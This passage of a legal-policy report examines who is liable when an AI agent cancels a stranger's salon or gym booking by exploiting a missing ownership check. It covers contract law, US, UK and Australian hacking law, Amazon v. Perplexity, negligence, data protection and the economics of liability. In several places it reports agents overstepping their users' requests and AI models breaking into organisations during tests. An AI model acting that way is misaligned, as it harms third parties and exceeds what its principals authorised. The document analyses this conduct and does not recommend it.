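| The software vendor | £2,000 | With the vendor, unless it can show that Priya broke its terms |
| Priya, the agent's user | None | She may owe something in contract, but is unlikely to have committed a crime |
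| The maker of the agent software | None | No court has decided whether it owes the others anything |
| The model developer | None | No court has decided this either |

### What the contracts say

Tom's simplest claim is against the salon, which agreed to cut his hair at ten. He doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, because a firm that fails to provide what it promised is normally in breach of contract whatever the reason. He could ask for his deposit back and perhaps his fares. If he had paid nothing in advance, the salon might argue that there was no binding contract.

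A place on a waitlist, as in the Australian gym case, is worth less because it gives only a chance of getting in. English courts can award damages for a lost chance. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a finalist in a beauty contest missed the last round because the organiser had not given her reasonable notice, and she recovered £100. But a gym member would first have to find out why she had lost her place, and then show that the gym had promised to keep the queue in order.

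The salon could then try to recover its £40 from the vendor. Vendors commonly cap their liability at the fees paid over the past year and exclude lost profits and goodwill. If the salon pays £50 a month, the cap would be £600, more than enough to cover the £40. The exclusion is the bigger obstacle, because a free haircut given to placate a customer looks much like a cost of preserving goodwill.

Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, British courts can strike out a liability limit in a supplier's standard terms if it is unreasonable. In *St Albans v ICL*, a software error had cost a council about £1.3 million, and the courts refused to enforce a £100,000 cap, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. A supplier could more easily defend a £600 cap on a £50 subscription.

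Australian salons have somewhat more protection. Australia's unfair-terms rules cover standard contracts with businesses that have fewer than 100 staff or an annual turnover below A$10 million, and since November 2023 courts have been able to fine firms that use unfair terms. A business that buys a service for A$100,000 or less also gets a statutory guarantee of due care and skill. But for services that people don't ordinarily buy for personal use, the vendor may limit its liability to supplying the service again, provided this is fair and reasonable.

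Priya may also be liable under contract law. A booking site's terms could prohibit customers from using agents or from changing other people's bookings, and Priya could break such a term without meaning to. She would be liable only if she had agreed to the term, and a court could still find it unfair to a consumer. A salon would also probably not sue a paying customer over £40.

### Hacking law in the United States

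The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds their authorized access. A person exceeds it by using permitted access to obtain or alter information they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Priya is entitled to use her account, so whether she exceeded her access depends on whether Tom's appointment was off limits to her.

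*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to search. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that the Act applies when someone enters restricted files, folders or databases, but not when they obtain permitted information for a bad purpose. The Court compared the question of access to whether a gate is up or down.

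In a footnote to Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court declined to say whether only technical barriers limit access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or whether contracts and policies do too. The answer could decide a case about a missing ownership check. The salon would never have agreed to let Priya cancel Tom's appointment, but its server does nothing to stop her. If only technical barriers count, the Act helps least when records are poorly secured.

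The closest American precedent did not settle the question either. In 2010 two men collected about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from AT&T's website by changing an identifier in the web address. The flaw was like the salon's, except that it only let them read data. A jury convicted one of the men, Andrew Auernheimer, under the CFAA, but a federal appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. In a footnote about New Jersey's hacking law, the court said nobody had shown that the men got past a code- or password-based barrier, but it did not decide the point. Auernheimer also knew what the program was doing, unlike Priya, who had only asked for a haircut.

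That lack of intent probably protects Priya from prosecution. She meant to use the salon's server, but through her own account and for a permitted purpose. The offences for damaging data don't fit her either. One requires intent to cause the damage, and the others apply to people without any authorization to use the computer.

Intent is just as hard to establish for the companies behind an agent. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests, some people asked why nobody had charged the companies. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general view that the break-ins probably did not violate the CFAA, in part because the Act requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. It contrasts this with the Morris worm of 1988, whose author was convicted although he had not meant to bring down parts of the internet. The appeals court held that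 prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but did not have to prove he intended the damage, whereas an agent's user may have intended neither.

Even a clear violation of the CFAA would rarely get Tom or the salon any money. Except in special cases such as physical injury, a civil claim requires losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and their combined losses fall far short. A vendor might reach the threshold if many agents used the same flaw, since the cost of investigating counts. The Act also bars claims for negligent design of software, so Tom can't sue the vendor under it for leaving out the check.

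### Amazon v. Perplexity

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading US case on whether an agent's user or its developer is the one using a website. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025, and a district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

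The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. According to Ropes & Gray, the decision depended on how Comet was built. Comet's assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

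Judges had struggled with the analogy at the hearing. One suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key that it used to enter Amazon's computers, and another asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report on Stockopedia.

If Priya's agent runs on her laptop and a model elsewhere sends it instructions, her case resembles Comet's, and the model developer probably would not be the one accessing the salon's server. Many agents instead use a browser on the developer's machines, which contact the salon's server directly. Ropes & Gray warns that this design may lead to a different result. Two agents could therefore do Tom the same harm while only one exposes its developer to a hacking claim.

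The ruling makes it harder to hold the developer responsible for access, but it identifies the user as the person who gained that access. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability and counted this against Amazon's reading of the Act. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves those users if Perplexity is not liable. The court did not have to answer that question because Amazon had not sued the users.

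Comet's users shopped through their own accounts, so the court also had no reason to consider an agent that changes a stranger's record. It limited its ruling to access under the CFAA on these facts and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, which includes negligence.

Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a website may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with that party. Continuing after a formal warning, it adds, can violate the CFAA. The court distinguished that case from Comet without overruling it. A salon owner who doesn't know that agents visit her site can't send such a warning.

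California's hacking statute has no $5,000 minimum, which would make it more useful to a small firm. But the court decided that the federal and state claims "rise and fall together", according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Although the state law defines access more broadly, it too depends on who accessed the computer or caused the access.

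In August, Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon had asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction, so it did not finally settle any of Amazon's claims. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Meta's Muse agent. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

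Contract claims of this kind can succeed. In an older dispute over automated copying of LinkedIn profiles, the Ninth Circuit read the CFAA narrowly, but the district court later found that the company hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray notes that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Unlike LinkedIn, a salon does not have lawyers or a great deal at stake.

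### Knowledge in Britain and Australia

British law would more readily treat the cancellation as unauthorised. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, authorisation depends on the consent of the person entitled to control the data, and a server can carry out a command without its owner's consent. In *Ex parte Allison* (1999), an American Express employee had permission to look at the customer accounts assigned to her but looked at others too. The House of Lords held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. By that reasoning, Priya's permission to cancel her own appointment does not extend to Tom's.

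Prosecutors would still have to prove what Priya knew, because the Act's basic offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised when they cause the computer to act. A more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers unauthorised acts that impair data. Recklessness about the impairment is enough for that offence, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. Priya didn't know this at the time, and only learned it from the agent afterwards. She would have much less of an excuse if she used the same method again.

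The Data Protection Act 2018 sets a lower bar by making it an offence to obtain personal data knowingly or recklessly without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. A user who told an agent to find out who had the ten o'clock appointment, without caring how, might conceivably commit this offence. Parliament wrote it for people who take or pass on data, so it doesn't naturally cover cancelling an appointment.

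Australia's Criminal Code has a similar structure. Changing data is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to change it. The offence of impairing data requires the person to know the change is unauthorised and to be at least reckless about its effect. A separate, lesser offence covers data restricted by an access control system. No court seems to have decided whether that includes records behind a login that any other customer can alter.

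The Code also treats a person as causing a change if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it. Priya's request might meet that test, because the agent wouldn't have visited the salon without it, but she would still lack the required knowledge.

A defendant who did know about the flaw could not safely argue that the server had allowed the change. In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), a man took A$200 from a cash machine with a card for an account he had closed. The machine was offline and paid anyone with a valid card and PIN. The High Court of Australia upheld his conviction for theft because the bank had not consented merely by programming the machine that way. The case concerned money and a deliberate trick, but the reasoning fits a server that does not check who owns a booking.

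Criminal law in both countries can therefore deal fairly well with a user who tells an agent to bump another customer. It is of little use when nobody made that choice, because the model isn't a person who can commit an offence and its developer normally knows nothing about the salon. A conviction would also do little for the victims unless the court ordered compensation.

### Negligence and California's AB 316

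To succeed in a negligence claim, Tom would have to prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. He wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended harm. The vendor left out a basic check, and the agent's maker let it change records without asking. A court could consider either careless, so showing that the defendant fell below a reasonable standard may not be the hardest step.

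Tom's main difficulty is that a wasted £15 fare is a purely economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. The salon's £40 loss is of the same type. Courts in all three countries are reluctant to award damages in negligence for such losses because they fear that one mistake could make a defendant liable to an unlimited number of people.

In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses lost trade when a large leak drove residents away. California's Supreme Court held that the gas company owed the businesses no duty to prevent purely economic losses. Forty years earlier, in *J'Aire v. Gregory*, the same court had allowed a restaurant to sue a building contractor for business lost through slow work on its premises, though the two had no contract. The difference was that the contractor had a special relationship with the restaurant, because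 the work was intended to benefit it. A vendor that runs a salon's diary knows that the salon's customers rely on it, so Tom could argue that his position is closer to the restaurant's. Priya's agent had no such connection with him before it cancelled his appointment.

English law has a comparable exception where the defendant has assumed responsibility towards the claimant. Australian courts look at how vulnerable the claimant was and whether the defendant knew that an identifiable group would suffer. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), potato growers succeeded on these grounds after losing their export market because a company had supplied diseased seed to a neighbouring farm. Tom can point out that he could not inspect the software and had no say in choosing it. No reported decision seems to apply any of these exceptions to a booking lost through an agent.

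California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. This applies to the model developer, the maker of the agent software, and Priya.

The law removes an excuse but does not create a new ground for liability. Tom still has to prove duty, fault and a recoverable loss. Defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame. A model developer could blame the vendor's missing check, for example, and the vendor could blame the agent. Foreseeability is becoming harder to contest, though, because Anthropic warned before releasing Opus 4.6 that the model could overstep, and the gym case has since been widely publicized.

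A Canadian tribunal reached a similar position without a statute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$800. A chatbot that misinforms its firm's own customer is an easier case than an agent that harms a stranger.

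The terms that users accept don't settle claims like Tom's, because he never agreed to them. They can limit what Priya recovers if her agent harms her, since AI companies commonly cap what they owe a user and open-source agents usually come with no warranty.

### Duties to protect customer data

British and European data protection law may give Tom a better claim than negligence, because it compensates financial loss and distress without requiring physical damage. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU, a personal data breach includes unlawful alteration or destruction as well as disclosure. A cancelled appointment can meet that definition, even if nobody read anything sensitive.

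The salon is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the vendor is its "processor". Both must take security measures appropriate to the risk. The salon must also choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees. Few micro businesses in the UK government's survey had formally reviewed their suppliers' security, and an owner who never asked the vendor about security would struggle to show that she had met this duty.

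Tom would have to prove that a breach of the rules caused him actual damage. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness, and that a controller has to prove its security was appropriate. British courts may take account of these rulings but needn't follow them. The salon can escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible. If both firms are responsible for the same damage, Tom can claim all of it from either, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other.

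Regulators can act against vendors directly. In March 2025 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Advanced Computer Software Group, which supplies software to the health service, £3.07 million for security failings as a data processor. A missing authorization check in a salon's appointment software would be very unlikely to attract a fine of that size. The salon might not have to report the incident, because the duty to notify the regulator within 72 hours doesn't apply if a breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

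In Australia, many salons have no duty under the Privacy Act 1988 to secure their customers' data, because the Act generally exempts businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less. The government agreed in principle in 2023 to remove the exemption, but the amendments Parliament passed in 2024 left it in place.

The exemption doesn't cover private firms that provide health services and hold health information, whatever their turnover. The Australian privacy regulator gives gyms as an example. A gym may therefore have a duty that a hairdresser renting the same booking software doesn't have. A software vendor with a turnover above A$3 million can be subject to the privacy law in its own right.

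Australians have also been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy since June 2025. The invasion must be intentional or reckless, so a claim would probably fail against a vendor that forgot an authorization check or a user who did not know what her agent was doing.

### Two European laws on software

The EU has adopted two laws that deal with defective software more directly. Neither is likely to compensate Tom.

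The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to protect them from unauthorised access, handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines go to the state, and the Act gives victims no right to compensation.

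The Act covers hosted software only partly. It treats a remote service as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the service's software and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without the service. A phone app for booking haircuts is a product, and the server that stores the appointments would normally be part of it. A booking service that customers use only through a website generally falls outside the Act. The same missing authorization check could therefore breach the Act at a vendor that offers an app but not at one that offers only a website.

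A separate EU directive on network security, NIS2, covers cloud services but generally excludes small providers, including many that might serve salons. A commercial booking plugin that salons install on their own sites counts as a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, but open-source software that nobody supplies commercially does not.

The new Product Liability Directive looks more promising for Tom at first, because it provides for compensation. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems and hosted services, as a product, and manufacturers can't contract out of their liability.

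But the directive compensates only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. Its preamble says that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability, so it doesn't cover Tom's fares or lost half-day. The agent did destroy data when it removed his appointment, but that data was part of a diary the salon keeps for its business. The salon can't claim either, because only natural persons can.

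The directive could matter if an agent cancelled a stranger's medical appointment and the delay made that person's illness worse, because it allows compensation for that kind of injury. The patient would still have to link the injury to a defect in the clinic's software or in the agent, and national courts have not yet decided such a case. The European Commission proposed another directive to help people sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

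### Proposals in Congress

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a draft bill from US Representative Lori Trahan. The bill would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan proposal on the most advanced models, goes further in some respects. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That description fits Tom's case, since he is a third party and nobody intended the cancellation. Under such a rule, he might not have to find a person who meant to break in, but he would still need a court to accept a lost appointment as a recoverable loss.

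The proposal is a long way from becoming law. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), while the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text. The proposal would include civil penalties for violations, but the announcement does not mention liability to third parties. It describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections, so California could presumably keep AB 316. According to Transformer, most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

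## Who should pay for repair and for harm

When software lacks an ownership check, someone has to pay to find and repair the flaw, ideally before an agent uses it, and someone has to compensate people like Tom if an agent uses it first. The best party to pay for one may be a poor choice for the other. A model developer can easily afford to compensate Tom, for example, but it can't edit the salon's booking software. An Atlantic Council report on software liability observes that improving security and providing redress "often point in different directions" when legislators design a system.

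### Three tests from law and economics

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, suggest putting the cost of accidents and pollution on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, whom lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider. If nobody knows who that is, they would charge the party that can most easily induce the right one to act. A salon, for instance, can't repair its vendor's code, but it can complain to the vendor or stop using its software. They add that a society may also care about who ends up richer and other questions of justice.

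They also distinguish two ways of protecting an entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants Tom's appointment has to buy it from him at a price he accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take it and pay what a court or other public body decides it is worth. An ownership check on the server works like a property rule, because Priya can't have Tom's ten o'clock appointment unless he gives it up. Compensation works like a liability rule, so somebody has to decide what a lost haircut was worth. That decision can easily cost more than the haircut, which is a good reason to pay for the check first.

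In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argues that if people could bargain for free, the amount of harm would not depend on who is liable. In his example, a rancher's third steer would destroy $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops each year. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give it up, and he loses that payment by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth the extra $3, so the liability rule affects how much money each of them has but not the size of the herd.

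Coase goes on to explain that real bargaining is expensive because people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Tom doesn't know that Priya has an agent, and thousands of salon customers can't negotiate with a software vendor they have never heard of. When bargaining is this expensive, the legal rule does affect how much harm occurs. Coase also warns that preventing harm to one party harms another. Blocking every agent from a booking page would protect Tom but inconvenience customers whose agents behave well.

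*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares negligence, under which an injurer pays only if it took too little care, with strict liability, under which it pays for any harm it causes. Both rules can lead motorists to drive carefully, but careful drivers still hit some pedestrians. Under negligence these drivers pay nothing, so they ignore the remaining risk when they decide how far to drive, and they drive too much. Strict liability makes them take that risk into account.

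For agents, this advantage of strict liability is tiny. If a cancelled booking costs the customer and the firm $50 in total, then at the middle estimate of one incident per 100,000 agent tasks, the average task does a twentieth of a cent of harm. Adding that to the price of a task would hardly change how often people use agents. How carefully companies build agents and booking software matters more, and a negligence rule can encourage that care if victims can enforce it.

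Shavell also shows that sellers who are not liable at all take too little care when customers can't tell which sellers are careful. Salons and gyms can't tell this about software vendors, so there is a good argument for making vendors pay for at least some of the harm.

### One repair for 3,000 gyms

Suppose a vendor serves 3,000 gyms and its server doesn't check who owns a booking. The vendor could find and repair the flaw for $10,000, or about $3.33 per gym. If each gym hired its own auditor for $1,000, the gyms would spend $3 million looking for the same flaw, and none of them could repair it because the vendor controls the code. These numbers are invented, but the vendor's repair would still be much cheaper than the audits if it cost $100,000.

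The comparison shows who should make the repair, but not that the repair is worth making. Suppose agents carry out 100 tasks a year at each gym, or 300,000 in total, and one in 5,000 causes an incident, which is the middle estimate for services with a flaw. The 60 incidents a year would cost $3,000 at $50 each, and the repair would pay for itself in a little over three years. With only ten tasks per gym, the harm would be $300 a year, and agents' mistakes alone would not justify the repair. But the same flaw may let people read or change other customers' records without an agent, and preventing one theft of a customer list could be worth more than preventing many lost gym classes.

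A repair that is worthwhile overall may still not make financial sense for the vendor. If one victim in 20 obtains compensation, the vendor expects to pay $150 a year, so it would need about 67 years to recover the $10,000 cost of the repair.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Victims of a lost booking will rarely sue, and a lawsuit over $50 costs far more than it recovers. Both points favour a direct requirement that servers check ownership. But vendors know their products better than a regulator does, so a detailed rulebook for booking software would probably work badly.

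### The firm, its vendor and the AI builder

A small firm has some influence over its vendor. It signs the contract, hears from unhappy customers and can switch vendors, so a gym that had to pay for lost bookings might demand better software. But the gym can't see whether the software checks ownership, and a customer paying $50 a month can't change a large vendor's terms. Making gyms responsible for repair would mostly lead to the 3,000 useless audits.

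The gym is better suited to compensate customers initially, because it knows who they are and a free class costs it little. If the vendor's contract gave the gym a standard credit of, say, $50 for each booking lost through a missing authorization check, they wouldn't have to argue over individual losses. A firm that commissioned its own software has no vendor to bill and should expect to pay for the repair itself, although moving to a shared product may be cheaper.

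Charging the vendor works less well if the vendor has little money. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that an injurer with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, since it can't lose more than it has. Suppose a two-person vendor with $30,000 has a 10% chance each year of leaking customer records and causing $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, but the vendor expects to lose only $3,000, so it would refuse to spend $5,000 a year on a precaution that removed the risk. Shavell finds the problem less serious under a negligence rule, because an injurer that takes proper care escapes liability.

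Even a tiny vendor can usually afford 60 credits of $50, so this problem matters more for large leaks than for lost bookings. It also affects volunteers who maintain free plugins. They might stop publishing their code if they became liable for it, and users would lose the free repairs they now get. It would be better to exempt unpaid maintainers and charge the companies that sell products built on their work.

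The company behind an AI application builder can change what its tool writes for every new customer, including the many who would never think to ask for an ownership check. Lovable's objection that customers must protect their own data is partly right, because only the salon knows who may cancel which bookings. But the tool doesn't need to know the salon's policy to start with a safe default, such as letting clients change only their own bookings until the owner specifies an exception. The company should pay for that default and for testing the applications it hosts. If an owner removes a check after a clear warning, she has a much weaker claim against the company.

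### The agent's user

Priya gains from the cancellation, and she could have told the agent in a few seconds not to touch other people's bookings. If users had to pay for what their agents did, more of them would give such instructions or choose careful agents.

But users can't easily foresee what an agent will do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, which makes it hard to find its user negligent. It predicts that proving negligence will become easier as the risks become better known. Some agents create other agents to do parts of a task. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if the developer's design kept the user from seeing what these other agents did, the user's failure to intervene shouldn't relieve the developer of responsibility.

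Priya can still give the appointment back if she learns about the cancellation in time. This is fair even if she did nothing wrong, and it is usually a small inconvenience for her. Requiring more of her is reasonable if she asked the agent to remove another customer, or if she let it use the same method again after learning how the method worked.

### Should model developers pay?

A few developers supply the models behind most agents, so one change in training could protect every booking site, including those that nobody maintains. These companies also have money and hold records that could show how often agents overstep. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two legal routes scholars have proposed to give developers a financial reason to make safer products. One would hold developers liable for defective product design, and the other would make them give up profits they earned unjustly at other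 people's expense.

Suppose 2,000 booking products lack an ownership check. Repairing them all at $10,000 each would cost $20 million and prevent all the incidents. If a $2 million change in the agent's training prevented 80% of the incidents, preventing each one would cost an eighth as much. By Calabresi and Melamed's test, the agent's developer would then be the cheapest cost avoider for most of the harm that agents do.

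The change in training wouldn't stop criminals or dishonest customers who can write a program, or models from other developers, including those that anyone can download and modify. The vendor's repair stops all of them from using that flaw. The two precautions are therefore only partial substitutes, and it makes sense for developers to pay for the change in training and vendors to pay for the repair.

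Making model developers pay for all the harm could weaken vendors' incentive to repair flaws. In the gym example, suppose the $10,000 repair lasts five years, and so costs $2,000 a year, and prevents $3,000 of harm a year. A vendor that has to pay for the harm will make the repair. If the model developer pays instead, the vendor saves nothing by repairing the flaw, so it won't.

Splitting the bill doesn't necessarily solve this. If the vendor is responsible for 60% of the harm, the repair saves it $1,800 a year but costs $2,000. The vendor will leave the flaw in place, even though the repair is worth more than it costs. Shavell proved a related result in 1980 for accidents between strangers. Each side would choose the right level of activity only if it bore the whole loss, and no rule based on care and harm can make both sides bear it.

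A negligence rule avoids the problem if the only careless party has to pay the full cost. Suppose the developer trained its model properly and gave its agent sensible limits, but the agent still cancels a stranger's class. A vendor that left out the ownership check would pay the full $3,000 a year, so it would make the repair. If the vendor had a proper check and a careless developer's agent found a way round it, the developer would pay. They would split the bill only if both were careless. Under this rule, each has a reason to take care as long as it expects the other to.

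This rule also has a limit. If better training has already prevented 80% of the incidents, the harm at these gyms falls to $600 a year, and even a vendor that pays for all of it won't spend $2,000 on the repair. Skipping the repair would be acceptable if agents were the only threat, but they aren't, so legislators have a reason to require the check outright instead of relying on damages from agent incidents to motivate vendors to add it.

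When courts divide fault, a small change in the percentages can also sharply change what each side pays. Some American rules deny any recovery to a victim who is 50% to blame, and others make a defendant liable for the whole loss once its share of fault reaches 51%. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) used scenarios about harm from generative AI to test whether mock jurors adjust the percentages to reach or avoid such thresholds. It also describes a 2026 Colorado law that divides fault between the developers and deployers of automated decision systems in certain discrimination cases. A similar rule for agents would give vendors and developers a known starting point, but few people would pay a lawyer to argue over shares of a $50 loss.

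Fixed shares, agreed in advance and settled once a year, would be more practical. Compensation of $50 per incident would cost $100,000 worldwide at the middle estimate of 2,000 incidents in 2028, and $18 million at the high estimate. The leading developers could afford either amount, but the stronger reason to charge them is that doing so would encourage them to count and reduce incidents.

### Insurers and taxpayers

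Insurers recover what they pay out through premiums, so policyholders share the cost. This is useful for rare, large losses, and insurers can charge careful firms less. But Shavell explained in 1986 why poorer firms may not buy insurance. If a firm with $30,000 insures itself against a $100,000 liability, 70% of its premium goes toward losses it could not have paid itself. Insurance Business' *Cowbell launches AI-native underwriting system* cites an estimate by the reinsurer Swiss Re that about 10% to 20% of small US businesses have cyber insurance, compared with 60% to 70% of large corporations.

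Insurers have also become warier of AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers used to cover AI-related losses under ordinary policies that didn't mention AI. In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising out of generative AI. One AI error can lead to thousands of identical claims, and insurers have little loss history to base prices on.

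Some insurers now sell separate cover for AI liability. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a policy for small and medium-sized firms that covers situations outside standard cyber and general liability insurance. IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* describes a policy that covers lawsuits resulting from the use of AI. It is unclear whether such policies would help a salon whose customer brought the agent, and a claim for one free haircut would probably fall below the salon's deductible.

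Public money makes most sense where nobody else can act, such as when a vendor has gone bankrupt or a plugin's maintainer has disappeared. Publicly funded testing can also protect customers who would never learn they were at risk. But taxpayers would subsidise vendors that skipped a basic check, and other vendors might wait for the state to find their mistakes. A government could limit this by paying to find flaws and leaving vendors to repair them. It would pay for repairs only where the software is still in use and has no solvent owner.

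### Six ways to pay for prevention or compensation

| Instrument | Who pays first | Effect on missing ownership checks | Main difficulty for small vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure defaults | AI builders and makers of programming frameworks | Prevents many of them in new software | Older products still need repair |
| Vendor liability with a safe harbour | Vendors | Gives vendors a reason to test and repair | Proving compliance has a fixed cost |
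| Mandatory agent insurance | Model developers, agent makers or users | Pays victims but leaves the flaw in place | May weaken the reason to repair |
| Free public scanning | Taxpayers | Misses most of them unless testers can log in | Vendors still have to make the repairs |
| Protection for people who report flaws | Nobody pays much | More people tell vendors about them | Someone has to read and act on the reports |
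| Repair funding from AI companies | AI companies | Can pay for testing and repair directly | Better-known projects may get the money |

Secure defaults probably prevent the most flaws for the money, because one company's programmers do the work for thousands of customers. Amazon did this in April 2023, when its cloud storage service began blocking public access to new storage areas by default, but it left existing ones as they were. A booking framework that refuses changes to other people's records by default would have the same limitation. Its maker could help existing customers by warning them and offering a tool that finds unguarded commands.

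Vendor liability would cover older products. Just Security sets out the usual objection that perfectly secure software is impossible, so a company that follows sensible practices shouldn't have to pay for every bug. A safe harbour meets this objection by protecting vendors that follow specified practices. In *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), the cybersecurity scholar Jim Dempsey discusses his proposal to judge the product when deciding liability and the development process when deciding who gets the safe harbour. Under this proposal, a missing ownership check could count as a basic product defect. A vendor might earn protection against claims for subtler flaws by testing every command with two accounts and fixing reported problems within a set time.

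Small vendors would pay the most per customer to prove compliance. If proof cost $10,000 a year, a vendor with 3,000 gyms would pay about $3.33 per gym, while one with 50 gyms would pay $200. A short, specific test that vendors can run themselves would be fairer than a general security certificate and would address this flaw more directly.

When each firm installs its own software, installing a repair may cost more in total than writing it. If a repair costs $10,000 to write and 3,000 gyms each spend $25 of staff time installing it, installation costs $75,000. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* compares security standards with liability for patching costs and liability for losses from attacks that come before a patch exists. Making a commercial plugin company pay for installation would encourage it to provide automatic updates. This rule would make little difference to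 a vendor that hosts its own software, since it already installs the repairs itself. August and Tunca (2011) find in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* that the best liability policy depends partly on how likely attackers are to strike before a patch is available.

Mandatory insurance for agents would resemble the cover drivers must buy. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they can't. Insurers would struggle to observe how much care an agent takes. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li writes that there is little record of what agents did and why, and that their behaviour can vary from one run to the next.

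Issuing a policy to an individual user would also cost far more than the average harm it would cover. At the middle estimate, someone who sends an agent on 12 errands a year would cause an average of about 0.6 cents of harm a year. If legislators want insurance, they would do better to require it of developers or agent makers, and to make them keep usable records as a condition of cover. Even then, insurance would mainly help with rare, serious cases, such as an agent that cancels a stranger's medical treatment.

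Poland already provides free scanning on a large scale. CERT Polska's *Annual Report 2025* says the national response team's scanner reported 374,068 vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes that year, about 20% more than in 2024. It rated 13,629 of them high severity. Nearly half of the total (183,700) involved outdated software, and most of the others involved issues such as encryption settings, email protection and exposed login pages. The total may include duplicates and false alarms, and it doesn't show how many owners made repairs.

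Small firms can benefit from the Polish scheme because companies may volunteer their web addresses. According to a 2024 presentation at the hack.lu security conference, broad scanning had been crucial to the scanner's success, and laws should not require a signed agreement with each organisation. Negotiating agreements with hundreds of thousands of website owners would incur the bargaining costs that Coase described.

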